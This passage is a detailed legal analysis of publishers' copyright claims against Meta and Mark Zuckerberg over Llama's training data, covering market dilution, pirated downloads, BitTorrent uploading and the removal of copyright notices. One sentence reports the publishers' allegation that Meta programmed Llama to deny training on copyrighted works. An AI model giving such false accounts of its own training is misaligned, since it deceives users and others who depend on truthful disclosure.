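| Can Llama write competing books? | A user got a 100-chapter novel from one prompt to Llama 3.1 70B; Llama wrote a travel guide in the style of a Hachette author | Evidence that such books are good enough to sell |
| Do AI-written books compete with the plaintiffs' own? | AI-written titles crowd Amazon's search results and sales rankings | A link between particular AI-written books and the plaintiffs' works |
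| How much do they reduce sales? | The volume of AI-written books "materially" displaces human-written ones | Sales figures |
| Would a model trained without copyrighted books do less harm? | Meta's employees called books the best training data; readers prefer the output of models trained on copyrighted works | A comparison of Llama with and without the books |

A complaint does not have to include proof, so the gaps in the last column are not a reason to dismiss the case. But some of the examples are weak. The publishers mention a writer who released three books in three months and left an AI prompt in the published text, and another who made a similar mistake and has published 171 books in seven years. They do not say that either writer used Llama. The second writer's seven years began well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI cannot explain all 171 books.

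Meta's own files may hold the best evidence on the fourth question. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books would improve Llama, and an employee later called it "the most valuable dataset that we have so far". If Meta measured how much the books improved Llama's long-form writing, the publishers could use the results. Meta would probably repeat that any single book makes a negligible difference, but that may not help much because Chhabria wants to compare Llama with a model trained on no copyrighted books at all.

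### Studies of AI-written books and readers' preferences

The publishers cite a 2026 study of hundreds of self-help titles in Amazon's "Success" category. AI had probably written about three-quarters of them. These books were published under hundreds of author names, and many came out within a short period.

That striking proportion is a share of titles, not of sales. A book that nobody buys takes no sales directly from other books, but thousands of them could make other books harder to find, which Chhabria was willing to count as harm. The publishers don't say which AI models wrote the books, and self-help may be unusually easy to produce with AI.

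On readers' preferences, the publishers seem to have in mind a 2025 study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. The researchers asked writers from graduate creative-writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and gave AI models the same task. Then 159 readers, 28 of them experts, compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI.

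When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. But when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. The median cost of the fine-tuning and writing was $81 per author.

This is useful evidence on Chhabria's fourth question because it shows that training on particular books can make a model's writing much more appealing. But Meta did not train Llama on one author at a time, and the researchers did not test Llama. Readers may also feel differently about a whole novel than about a page or two, especially if they know a machine wrote it.

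Neither study measured lost sales, and the publishers cite none that did. Such a study would be difficult to design. If AI-written romances are flooding the market, they hurt every human-written romance, including those that Meta never copied. Comparing books that Meta trained on with similar books that it did not could therefore show the same decline in both groups and wrongly suggest that there was no harm.

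A better approach would be to compare sales in categories with many AI-written books to sales in categories with few, before and after the models appeared. The publishers could use their years of sales records for this. They would still have to separate Llama's effect from that of ChatGPT and other models, unless Chhabria lets them rely on the harm that would follow if every AI company behaved like Meta. The Supreme Court's test in Campbell gives them a good argument that he should.

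### Fiction, textbooks and journals

Dilution is most plausible for genre fiction and practical guides. Chhabria thought that sales of typical romance and spy novels could fall substantially, and that books on subjects like gardening were also vulnerable, because readers care less about who wrote them. Hachette's travel guides and Cengage's barbering manual are similar practical books. The publishers report that Llama wrote a convincing guide to Watkins Glen, a New York state park, in the voice of Becky Lomax, who has never written about the park.

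Market harm is harder to show for the novels in the complaint. Turow, N.K. Jemisin and Lemony Snicket are well known, and many people who buy their books want a book by that particular author. Chhabria doubted that AI-written books would take many sales from such writers. The publishers would have a stronger argument with the lesser-known authors in their catalogs.

Textbooks sell differently from other books because an instructor usually chooses them and the students have to buy them. The main threat to their sales may be that students will skip the assigned book because Llama can explain the material and write practice questions for free. The publishers make this argument about study guides, which they also sell. Competing titles may be a smaller threat, because few instructors are likely to assign an AI-written calculus textbook they found on Amazon.

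Chhabria's reasoning about dilution might extend to this kind of substitution, but his examples were competing books and articles, not a chatbot that answers questions. The publishers would also have to rule out other explanations for falling sales, such as rentals, used copies and free online textbooks.

The dilution argument is probably weakest for Elsevier's journals. University libraries subscribe because their researchers need particular findings, and an AI-written article cannot replace a report of a real experiment. In the publishers' own example, someone asked Llama to write an Elsevier paper about the effect of a plant compound on mouse cartilage cells, and it invented the data and several of the citations.

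Elsevier has a better argument about its AI tools. Journal publishers sell tools that answer scientific questions using articles they own or have licensed, and the publishers allege that people who get convincing answers from Llama will not pay for these tools. That would make Meta a more direct competitor, as Ross was to Westlaw. But Meta could reply that the harm is to Elsevier's software, not its articles, and that Elsevier is really asking to control who may build AI with those articles, which raises the circularity problem again.

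## Whether fair use covers how Meta obtained the copies

Three of the six counts concern how Meta obtained the publishers' works to train Llama. Count I covers downloads from shadow libraries, Count II covers web scrapes, and Count IV covers the pieces of files that Meta sent to other people while torrenting. Judge Chhabria has found downloads from shadow libraries to be fair use, but only for the thirteen Kadrey authors. He has not yet decided whether fair use covers the scrapes or the uploading.

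The Copyright Act gives owners control over each act of copying, so plaintiffs can challenge a download separately from the training. Meta therefore needs a defense for the download, even though some critics of the lawsuits think these claims miss the point. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in Kadrey, objected that the authors were trying to "side-step fair use" by suing over how Meta got the books instead of what it did with them.

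### Downloads from shadow libraries

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed over how far later training can excuse a pirated download.

In Bartz, Alsup judged the downloaded copies separately from the training. He concluded that Anthropic had acquired the books to build a permanent library "available for any number of further uses", of which training was only one. He saw nothing transformative in that purpose, because people who want a book on hand in case they need it normally buy it.

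Chhabria judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose. Because the training was transformative, he wrote, "so too was Meta's downloading of those books". On this view, making the pirated copy is a step toward the final use, much like a critic copying a film to write about it.

Both approaches have awkward results. Under Alsup's approach, a company can owe damages for how it obtained a book that it could lawfully have trained on if it had bought a copy. Under Chhabria's, a company with a sufficiently transformative purpose may never have to buy the book, even if it is widely sold. The older cases don't settle the matter, because the companies that won them had mostly started with legitimate copies. Accolade bought Sega's game cartridges, and Google scanned books that libraries owned.

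Chhabria's approach also doesn't protect the downloads independently of the training. If the publishers proved market dilution and he decided that the training was not fair use, Meta would probably lose on Count I as well as Count III. Under Alsup's approach, Meta could win on training and still lose on the downloads, a risk Anthropic faced when it settled.

Meta (2026) says that the two rulings differ because the facts of the cases differed, and that nobody in Kadrey rebutted its evidence that it used the authors' books only to develop its models. The publishers can try to rebut that evidence. Their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* alleges that Meta first torrented LibGen in 2022 "just for pure exploration" and, because of "legal limitations", did not train any language model on those files that fall. It also cites an employee's testimony that he compared LibGen's contents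 with a publisher's catalog, and links that comparison to Meta's decision to abandon licensing.

Neither activity is training. Chhabria might treat the 2022 download as research that led to training, but that description is harder to apply to checking which books a company can avoid paying for. If Meta kept pirated files for several purposes, its conduct would look more like Anthropic's. The publishers would still need to show that Meta used their own works in this way, and a single catalog search is very different from keeping a permanent library of everything.

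### Text from web scrapes

Shadow libraries supplied only part of Llama's training data. Much more of it came from Common Crawl, which has been copying web pages since 2008. Meta used two filtered versions of Common Crawl. Meta made one, CCNet, by removing duplicates, navigation menus, cookie warnings and similar clutter, and Google made the other, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4).

The publishers say CCNet made up 67% of Llama 1's training data (3.3 terabytes) and C4 made up 15% (783 gigabytes), for a total of 82%. Chhabria's figure of about two-thirds for Common Crawl probably leaves out C4.

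According to the publishers, C4 contains books scraped from b-ok.org, a Z-Library pirate site that US authorities later seized. They also name the pirate sites OceanofPDF and WeLib, and say that C4 draws on at least 27 more sites that the US government has identified as markets for piracy or counterfeits. The third-largest source in C4 is Scribd, a subscription library that pays for the books it offers. The publishers claim that Common Crawl got around Scribd's paywall and copied their works.

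They also point out that the copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4. That is weak evidence about books, because ordinary web pages often have a copyright notice at the bottom. Searching C4 for each of the publishers' sample works would be much more useful than counting symbols, and the publishers should be able to do this because anyone can download C4.

*Kadrey* does not settle the question for Meta. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Chhabria noted that Books3 was the only listed source for Llama 1 and 2 that contained the authors' works, so he had no reason to decide whether copying Common Crawl was fair.

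His approach to downloads would probably favor Meta here too, since Meta copied the scrapes to train models. Meta could also cite Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds him. Perfect 10 sold nude photographs, and other websites had posted some of them without permission. Google's image search copied those pictures from the infringing sites and showed them as thumbnails. The court held that the thumbnails were probably fair use and rejected the argument that the infringing sources ruled out fair use.

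The comparison is limited because Google's thumbnails directed people to web pages, while Llama gives them text. The publishers also say Meta knew what it was copying because it had filtered Common Crawl for quality, discarding spam but keeping pirated books. But using software to filter billions of pages does not mean anybody at Meta noticed a particular textbook. Employees who torrented LibGen knew they were downloading from a pirate site, so Meta's position seems stronger on the scrapes than on the shadow libraries.

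The paywalls may matter less than they first appear to. Section 1201, a separate part of copyright law, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but none of the six counts relies on it. Common Crawl did the scraping, not Meta. Its executive director has defended the practice by saying that "robots are people too" and should be able to read the books for free. The publishers have a better argument about the market, since they and Scribd charge for this text and Meta got it for free.

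### How BitTorrent exchanges files

BitTorrent software downloads a file, or a bundle of files, in pieces from a group of users called a swarm. Each piece consists of smaller blocks.

The system depends on people uploading as well as downloading. Users who upload more generally get faster downloads, and the software can temporarily refuse to send data to someone who uploads nothing, which is called choking. Strictly, "seeding" means uploading after one has a complete copy, while a person who is still downloading is "leeching". Many people, including Meta's employees, use "seeding" for uploading both during and after the download.

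This distinction matters because Meta seems to have limited only one kind of uploading. David Choffnes, an expert for the Kadrey authors, found that Meta had used a script to stop uploading once a download was complete, according to TorrentFreak's *Meta's BitTorrent Uploads of 'Pirate Library' Data Equaled 30% of Downloads*. He found no such restriction while a download was in progress.

Even so, showing that Meta uploaded data does not prove that it distributed a particular book. Shadow libraries often bundle many books into one torrent, and other users may have requested pieces of only some of them from Meta. The law is also unsettled on how much the publishers must show. In Perfect 10, the Ninth Circuit said that distribution requires "actual dissemination" of a copy. In Napster, the same court had earlier held that people who listed songs for others to take violated the distribution right.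 The publishers can cite Napster to argue that offering a book is enough, but their case would be much stronger with proof that Meta sent it.

### What the torrenting figures measure

The publishers give several figures for the scale of Meta's torrenting:

| Amount | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 134.6 terabytes | Downloads between April and July 2024 | Which works the files contained |
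| 40.42 terabytes | Uploads in the same months | Which pieces Meta sent, to whom, and how often it sent the same ones |
| Over 267 terabytes | All the pirated material that Meta allegedly torrented | How much of it was duplicate files, and how much Meta used in training |

They attribute the first two figures to Meta's logs, and both appear to come from records that Meta handed over in Kadrey. Meta had torrented on computers it rented from Amazon Web Services, whose cost and usage data showed how much traffic went in and out. Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, Meta's own expert, concluded from this data that uploads between April and July 2024 were at most about 30% of downloads. Dividing 40.42 by 134.6 also gives about 30%.

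These usage data measure traffic, not books. They also cover only four months, so they don't show what Meta uploaded when it torrented LibGen in 2022 and 2023. The larger figure comes from the Kadrey plaintiffs, who had already told Chhabria that Meta torrented at least 267.4 terabytes from known pirate sources.

The publishers' comparisons give only a rough idea of these amounts. They equate 40 terabytes with 5 million books of 650 pages, or about 8 megabytes per book. At that rate, 267 terabytes would be about 33 million books, but the publishers describe it as "hundreds of millions of publications". The difference might be because journal articles are smaller files than books. Neither number is a count of the works Meta copied.

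The two experts in Kadrey disagreed about how likely the traffic was to include individual authors' works. Choffnes calculated a chance of more than 99.99999% that Meta had uploaded at least one piece of the plaintiffs' works. Frederiksen-Cross replied that Choffnes's model was unsuitable and "grossly inflates the probability of distribution".

A simplified calculation, which is not Choffnes's own, helps to explain how such a high figure is possible. Suppose that Meta had a 30% chance of uploading any given piece, independently of the others. The chance that it uploaded at least one of *n* pieces would be:

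1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>

The probability that Meta uploaded at least one piece exceeds 99.99999% with 46 pieces, but is only 51% for a single book stored in two pieces. A claim that Meta uploaded something by one of thirteen authors is therefore much easier to support than a claim that it uploaded a specific book.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Some torrents may have been far more popular than others, and Meta may have sent the same pieces of those torrents many times. If nobody else was downloading a torrent when Meta was, Meta probably uploaded none of it. Forty terabytes of uploads could include a small part of almost every file or many copies of relatively few files.

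The experts also disagreed about Meta's firewall, which blocked connections from unknown computers. Choffnes thought a BitTorrent feature called hole-punching might have bypassed it, while Frederiksen-Cross said this would not necessarily happen.

### What Meta admitted in Hobbs

Meta's answer to the Hobbs authors settles some of these disputes. According to PayAuthors, Meta admitted that it had downloaded data from LibGen in about October 2022 and on other occasions, directly and by torrent. It also admitted obtaining data from Books3, Anna's Archive, Z-Library and Sci-Hub to research, develop and train certain Llama models. On uploading, it admitted only that "some data was uploaded" while it downloaded parts of datasets by BitTorrent.

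Meta conceded it had no license for the works in that case and denied the remaining allegations. It does not appear to have admitted how much it uploaded, or that any of the data came from the Hobbs authors' books. The admission about Sci-Hub, a pirate collection of research articles, could be particularly useful to Elsevier.

A defendant's admission in an answer binds it only in that case. The publishers can offer Meta's answer in Hobbs as evidence, and Meta could explain or qualify it. But Meta would struggle to deny that it had torrented anything from LibGen.

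### Meta's defense of the uploading

In Kadrey, Meta makes two main arguments about uploading, which it may repeat against the publishers. First, it argues that it distributed nothing. Frederiksen-Cross says that even if Meta sent out small blocks of data, the recipients could not have used them. Copyright Alliance's *Meta Proposes Expanding Fair Use to Excuse its Commercial-Scale Piracy* describes Meta's position as requiring proof that other people actually received the works.

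TorrentFreak notes that the blocks are useful because they form complete books when combined with data from other users, which is how BitTorrent is designed to work. If each participant could escape liability because its own contribution was small, no one would be liable when a swarm distributed a whole book. But this objection does not fill the gap in the evidence about which books' blocks Meta sent.

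Meta's second argument is that any distribution was fair use. It told the authors in December 2025 that it would raise this defense and set it out in a February 2026 filing, which TorrentFreak covered in *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* (2026). Meta argues that BitTorrent uploads automatically during a download, so the uploading was an inseparable part of getting books for a transformative purpose. Meta also says it chose torrenting because this was "more efficient and reliable" than other methods.

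Hartnett (2026), one of Meta's lawyers, described a narrower defense in a letter to Chhabria. She said it was aimed mainly at the authors' theories that they could recover damages without proving their works had reached anyone. She did not rule out using it against proven uploads, but her emphasis may mean Meta considers those harder to defend.

The authors reply that sharing files is a different use from training a model. They had made this argument by April 2025, according to *Kadrey book authors to Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases. In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (Morton and Pritt, 2026), the authors quoted Chhabria's statement in a 2022 case about Twitter that it was "obvious" that sharing copyrighted music through peer-to-peer systems is not fair use.

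That remark is awkward for Meta. Meta will probably give the same answer as for Napster, that it wanted training data and any uploading was a side effect, or at most something it did in exchange for faster downloads.

The evidence does not fit the word "inseparable" very well. Meta has admitted downloading parts of LibGen directly, without BitTorrent. The publishers say that employees returned to torrenting in 2023 because direct downloads were too slow. Meta's script also shows that the company could control some of the uploading. Limiting uploads during a download might have slowed it, but Meta could still have obtained the files. The argument would be more persuasive for any collection that Meta could get in bulk only by torrent.

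Some Meta employees saw the problem at the time. In early 2024, according to the authors, Meta asked an engineer, Jelmer Van Der Linde, to torrent Anna's Archive. He refused, telling his manager that it would mean "seeding while download is in progress" and that re-uploading copyrighted material was "not very legal". Meta disputes how the authors characterize documents like this one. The message makes it harder for Meta to say that the uploading was a surprise, though an engineer's opinion about the law does not decide whether Meta infringed.

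Market harm could also be easier to prove for uploads than for training. A pirated copy of a novel replaces the novel directly, so the publishers would not need to show that anyone used Llama to write competing books. Meta can respond that the same files were already available from other users and that its uploads made little difference. But courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same thing, and widespread file sharing would fairly clearly harm the market for the books.

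Fair use looks like a weaker defense for uploading than for downloading. On Count IV, Meta probably has a better chance if it points to the lack of proof about individual works.

### The 2026 rulings on torrenting

Chhabria has issued several orders about the torrenting claims this year, but none decides whether uploading can be fair use. In his June 2025 ruling in Kadrey, he left the distribution claim open because the record was incomplete. In March 2026, he let the authors add a claim for contributory infringement. In that order, he raised the possibility that the way BitTorrent works could protect Meta from the distribution claim, but he thought this defense might not work against the new claim, which he called potentially stronger.

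This matters for the publishers because their only contributory infringement claim, Count V, is against Zuckerberg, who they say approved the torrenting. They rely on direct distribution against Meta itself, so they are more exposed to a defense based on how BitTorrent works. They could ask to amend their complaint, as the Kadrey authors did.

A few days later, Chhabria refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim. He found it plausible that torrenting required Meta to upload the works, according to MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026). If uploading was unavoidable, the plaintiffs can more easily show that it happened, but Meta can also more easily argue that it was part of the download.

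It is unclear how well the contributory claims will hold up. In Cox Communications v. Sony Music, the Supreme Court held in March that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Plaintiffs can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was "tailored to infringement", as MLex reported. Meta promptly told Chhabria about the decision. But his ruling did not mention it and focused largely on what Meta knew, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026).

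In June, Eumi Lee, another judge in the same district, refused to dismiss a suit by Strike 3 Holdings and a related company, which own adult films. The companies allege that computers linked to Meta torrented at least 2,396 of their films between 2018 and 2025. Meta argued that the companies had not shown it trained any model on the films, and that employees or visitors might have downloaded them for personal use.

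In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the companies suing Meta did not need to allege training, because they were suing over the torrenting itself. She also found it plausible that Meta was responsible, given signs that the downloads were coordinated. At this stage Meta did not dispute that downloading and uploading are infringing acts, and it did not seek dismissal on fair-use grounds. The order therefore supports the publishers' decision to plead torrenting separately from training, but it does not indicate whether Meta's defense will succeed.

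The Ninth Circuit will not settle the matter soon. On July 8, Chhabria decided that the Kadrey authors must wait to appeal his fair-use ruling until it can go to the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Under the schedule in the *Joint Case Management Statement*, the authors' first summary judgment brief on their remaining claims is due December 11, 2026, and Meta's a month later.

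Much of that dispute will be between experts. In September, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to order OpenAI and Anthropic to give plaintiffs in three related cases their records of torrent software and settings. He reasoned that the plaintiffs' expert could test the software without those records, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports. Such tests can show how a program normally behaves, but they cannot establish what Meta uploaded in 2024 if no list of those uploads exists.

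### Whether bad faith matters

The publishers allege that Meta knew it was using pirated material and tried to hide that. They quote an employee who was "not sure" Meta could use its own internet addresses to load "pirate content" through torrents. They also allege that Meta masked those addresses to avoid the "risk of tracing back" the activity to its servers. This evidence could show that any infringement was willful, which affects damages, but its relevance to fair use is uncertain.

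The Supreme Court has been inconsistent on whether bad faith weighs against fair use. In Harper & Row, it counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against the magazine. In Google v. Oracle, it doubted that bad faith has any role and repeated a judge's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". Chhabria wrote in Kadrey that the law on this question was "in flux", as quoted in the news article *Judge: Pirate libraries may have profited from Meta torrenting 80TB of books*.

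The Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report, which said that knowingly using a pirated dataset should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". That seems sensible, because a company's knowledge does not change how its copying affects book sales, and a company that believes its copying is fair may still know that the website it copies from is illegal.

Chhabria suggested that the source of the books could count against Meta if its downloads benefited the people who run shadow libraries and so helped them to continue. The authors now argue that Meta subsidized LibGen and Anna's Archive by covering some of their data-transfer costs. BitTorrent makes this possible because any data Meta uploaded was data someone else did not have to supply. How much this helped the libraries is a factual question, and it could matter more to fair use than what Meta's employees wrote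 to each other.

### The alleged switch to scanned print books

Meta may since have begun buying and scanning print books. In October 2026, 231 authors filed four suits alleging that Meta started buying books in bulk around mid-2025 and used the scanned text to train its Muse models. The authors call the operation Project Vellum and say Meta disclosed it in the related cases, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026).

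If the allegation is true, Meta's position could be stronger for Muse Spark, which the suit also covers, because Alsup held in Bartz that Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought was fair use. Meta would still have to defend the training itself, and buying books in 2025 would not excuse earlier downloads.

The scanning could even hurt Meta's defense of those downloads. A company that can buy and scan books in bulk has a practical alternative to torrenting, although scanning costs more and takes longer. Meta could answer that its scanning in 2025 does not prove that bulk scanning was practical in 2022. The publishers could dispute that more easily if they showed that Meta had considered buying and scanning books at the time.

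## The claims over copyright notices and against Zuckerberg personally

The claim over copyright notices (Count VI) and the claims against Zuckerberg mostly depend on Meta having infringed, so Meta's fair-use defense could defeat them as well.

### What section 1202(b) requires

Section 1202(b)(1) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI), such as an author's name or a copyright notice, without permission. To violate it, a person must also know, or have reason to know, that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. A magazine designer who crops out a photographer's credit to fit the page acts intentionally but may not meet this second requirement.

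The Ninth Circuit read the second requirement strictly in Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018). Real estate photographers sued a company whose software stripped identifying data from their image files. They lost because they could only speculate that someone might infringe as a result. The court required evidence, such as a pattern of past conduct, that the company had reason to expect its software to lead to infringement.

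### The scripts and the innocent explanation

The publishers' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* alleges that Meta wrote scripts to delete copyright management information from the LibGen files and also deleted it from every book in Books3. Meta allegedly left this information in public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, even though it trained Llama on both kinds of books at the same time. The publishers argue that routine cleaning would have treated all the books alike.

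The senior manager of Meta's Llama research team gave an innocent explanation, writing that Meta sometimes removed copyright text "as part of common cleaning because it is very repeated across datasets". Developers often delete repeated text because a model that sees the same sentence thousands of times tends to memorize it. Public-domain books may also contain fewer modern copyright notices, though they still have titles and authors' names. Comparing the scripts Meta used on each collection would show whether it treated the collections differently.

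Meta's explanation that it was cleaning the text helps it only with the second mental requirement. Deleting text because it is repetitive is still intentional. The statute does not require a motive to conceal, and the second requirement is met if Meta had reason to know that the deletions would hide an infringement.

The publishers quote an employee's warning that media coverage of Meta's use of a pirated dataset "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". They also say that Meta stopped naming its training data after Llama 1 and that employees agreed never to disclose the use of LibGen. This is good evidence that Meta wanted to keep its sources secret, but it does not directly show why anyone wrote the scripts.

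Some of the publishers' other evidence fits the theory less well. They allege that Meta programmed Llama to deny training on copyrighted works, but they also quote output stating that it was trained on a digital copy of Turow's *Presumed Innocent*. They point out that the calculus passage did not mention Stewart or Cengage. But a copyright notice is normally at the front of a textbook, so a faithful continuation of a page in the first chapter would not have included one.

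### How fair use defeated the claim in Kadrey

The Kadrey authors tried a similar claim several times. In November 2023, Judge Chhabria dismissed their first version because they had alleged nothing to show that Llama distributed their books, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). In March 2025, he allowed a new version, over the removal of CMI, to proceed on only one theory. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta* (2025) quotes him as finding a "reasonable, if not particularly strong, inference" that Meta had removed the notices to keep Llama from repeating them and revealing what was in its training data.

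Meta had publicly named Books3 as a source for the first Llama model, but Chhabria did not think this ruled out a motive to hide other datasets used for later models. By the same reasoning, the publishers' claim is probably stronger for LibGen than for Books3.

He also held that the authors had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough for a federal court to hear the claim. Two judges in New York had recently disagreed about this in suits that news organizations brought against OpenAI. Chhabria agreed with the one who compared removing CMI to interfering with property. Meta still contests the point in Entrepreneur Media's case, where it pleads that any removal caused no concrete harm.

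Chhabria ended the Kadrey claim over copyright notices on June 27, 2025, two days after his fair-use ruling. He relied mainly on the wording of two statutory sections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Section 1202(b)(1) requires a link to "an infringement", and section 107 provides that fair use is not one. Because he had found Meta's copying to be fair use, he concluded that removing the notices could not have helped or hidden any infringement.

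He also reasoned that it would make little sense for Congress to excuse people who make fair use of a work and then penalize them because they "removed some boilerplate in doing so". Removing CMI can also be a crime if someone does it willfully for commercial purposes, and he found it "inconceivable" that Congress meant to punish someone for assisting a lawful use.

The authors relied on Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group, a case about a radio station that posted a photograph online without the photographer's credit. In 2015 a federal judge in New Jersey held that a claim under section 1202(b) could survive a finding of fair use. He noted that the statute does not require an actual infringement, and that a person can intend to assist one that never happens. Chhabria replied that the copying in a fair-use case is lawful even when it is complete, so it is not an unfinished infringement.

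Chhabria's reading seems better, because Meta could hardly conceal an infringement that did not exist. But the publishers may have a way around it, because they also allege that removing CMI makes it easier for other people to infringe. Meta's fair use would not excuse someone who unlawfully copied text that Llama had produced without a notice. Chhabria did not think the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had plausibly alleged anything of this kind, and under *Stevens* the publishers would need evidence that Meta had reason to expect it.

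### What would happen if fair use failed

If Chhabria decided that training Llama on the publishers' works was not fair use, the main obstacle to Count VI would disappear, but the publishers would still have to show that Meta deleted the notices from their own works and had reason to know this would hide the infringement. Evidence from Kadrey could help them, since the plaintiffs there alleged that Meta knew Llama was "prone" to memorizing and repeating CMI unless someone removed it.

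Meta could respond that it honestly believed the training was fair. Chhabria noted in his June 27 order that, in the Ninth Circuit, a reasonable belief in fair use prevents a finding of willful infringement. He used this point to reject *Murphy* and did not decide what happens when such a belief turns out to be wrong. The belief might not be enough under section 1202(b), because a company can have reason to know that its copying may be unlawful while sincerely hoping that it isn't.

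If Meta lost only on the torrenting claims, that would help the publishers less. In a footnote, Chhabria wrote that the authors' CMI claim would fail even if Meta had unlawfully distributed their books. A copyright notice in Llama's output might reveal that Meta had trained on a book, but not that Meta had uploaded it to other people. Much the same is true of downloads, since the notice would not show where Meta got its copy.

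Chhabria may consider another CMI claim against Meta before he reaches the publishers' case. In March 2026 he refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's claim under the same provision, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

### What Zuckerberg allegedly approved

The publishers say that Zuckerberg authorized the torrenting and the use of pirated books for training. Their most specific evidence is an April 2023 message in which a Meta employee in New York confirmed that the company had decided to torrent from a pirate site only after a "prior escalation to MZ". They also allege that Zuckerberg "demanded a solution" when engineers could not find enough training material, and that Meta halted its licensing talks after someone referred the question to him.

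The message shows that the issue reached Zuckerberg, but not what he was told or what he said. Later events suggest that he approved. Publishers Weekly, in its article on the Kadrey ruling, reported that he approved the use of unlicensed material after the licensing talks stalled. But the publishers quote nothing Zuckerberg said or wrote about LibGen.

The dates also limit what the message can prove. Its date fits the LibGen downloads of spring 2023, but Meta had already torrented LibGen in 2022. The publishers say that Zuckerberg and other executives authorized all 267 terabytes of torrenting, including downloads from Anna's Archive in 2024, but they cite no similar message about the 2024 downloads.

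A document in Kadrey about who approved the torrenting from Anna's Archive might fill part of that gap. The authors want Meta to reveal its redacted parts under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection for communications with lawyers if the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement*, Magistrate Judge Hixson rejected that challenge, and in June 2026 he rejected others like it. The authors could still ask Chhabria to overrule him. It is not publicly known whether the redacted text mentions Zuckerberg.

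Much of the publishers' remaining evidence concerns Zuckerberg's general involvement in AI. They say he personally recruited researchers, and they quote Meta's president saying that Zuckerberg had moved his desk into the AI lab and was "coding all day long". This makes it more plausible that he knew about important decisions, but it does not show that he made this one.

### Direct liability of a corporate officer

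In Counts I to IV, the plaintiffs sue Zuckerberg as a direct infringer, although nobody claims that he downloaded the books himself. In the Ninth Circuit, corporate officers are generally liable for wrongs that they authorize, direct or take part in, even on the company's behalf, but being in charge of the company is not enough to make them liable.

Meta has benefited from this rule. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), Meta, then called Facebook, persuaded the Ninth Circuit to hold a small startup's chief executive personally liable for accessing Facebook's computers without permission. The executive admitted that he had controlled and directed the campaign involved. This is harder to prove about the head of a company as large as Meta, because many other managers could have made the decision.

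An important advantage of this theory for the publishers is that direct infringement does not require knowledge that the copying is unlawful, so they would mainly have to prove that Zuckerberg authorized it. He could argue that authorizing someone else's copying is contributory infringement, which has stricter requirements. The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026, which may make that argument more attractive.

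### Contributory liability after Cox v. Sony

The case that narrowed it, Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, concerned an internet provider whose customers had shared songs over BitTorrent. Cox kept serving some customers after repeated notices that they were infringing, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement.

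Inducement, or active encouragement, is the only one of the Court's two ways to prove intent that fits the allegations against Zuckerberg. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing company that was liable partly because it had marketed its software to Napster's users.

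Lower courts had also held defendants liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the seven-justice majority seemingly rejected that test. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had limited secondary liability unnecessarily.

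The publishers sued about six weeks later, and they seem to have written Count V with *Cox* in mind. They allege that Zuckerberg "actively encouraged" Meta's torrenting by authorizing, approving or directing it. If they prove this, *Cox* probably won't protect him, because an instruction from a chief executive is at least as strong an encouragement as an advertisement. After *Cox*, however, it would probably not be enough to show only that he knew about the torrenting and let it continue.

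The publishers may also have to prove their allegation that Zuckerberg knew the torrenting was infringement. The Supreme Court requires that kind of knowledge for inducing patent infringement, and it borrowed Grokster's inducement rule from patent law. Zuckerberg could say he believed Meta's copying was fair use. But if he based that belief on legal advice, he might have to disclose the advice to use it in his defense.

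The publishers have not pleaded vicarious liability, a third way of holding one person responsible for another's infringement. It applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even without knowing about it. *Cox* did not change that doctrine. The publishers already allege that Zuckerberg controls Meta and that its AI work has increased his wealth, so they could try to add the claim. Showing a direct profit would be difficult, since many things affect Meta's share price.

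### Zuckerberg's testimony and the other executives

Zuckerberg has apparently not yet responded to the publishers' complaint, so the best guide to his position is his deposition in Kadrey, where he was a witness but not a defendant. Meta opposed the deposition, but Hixson (2024) allowed it, citing evidence that Zuckerberg directly supervised Meta's AI products.

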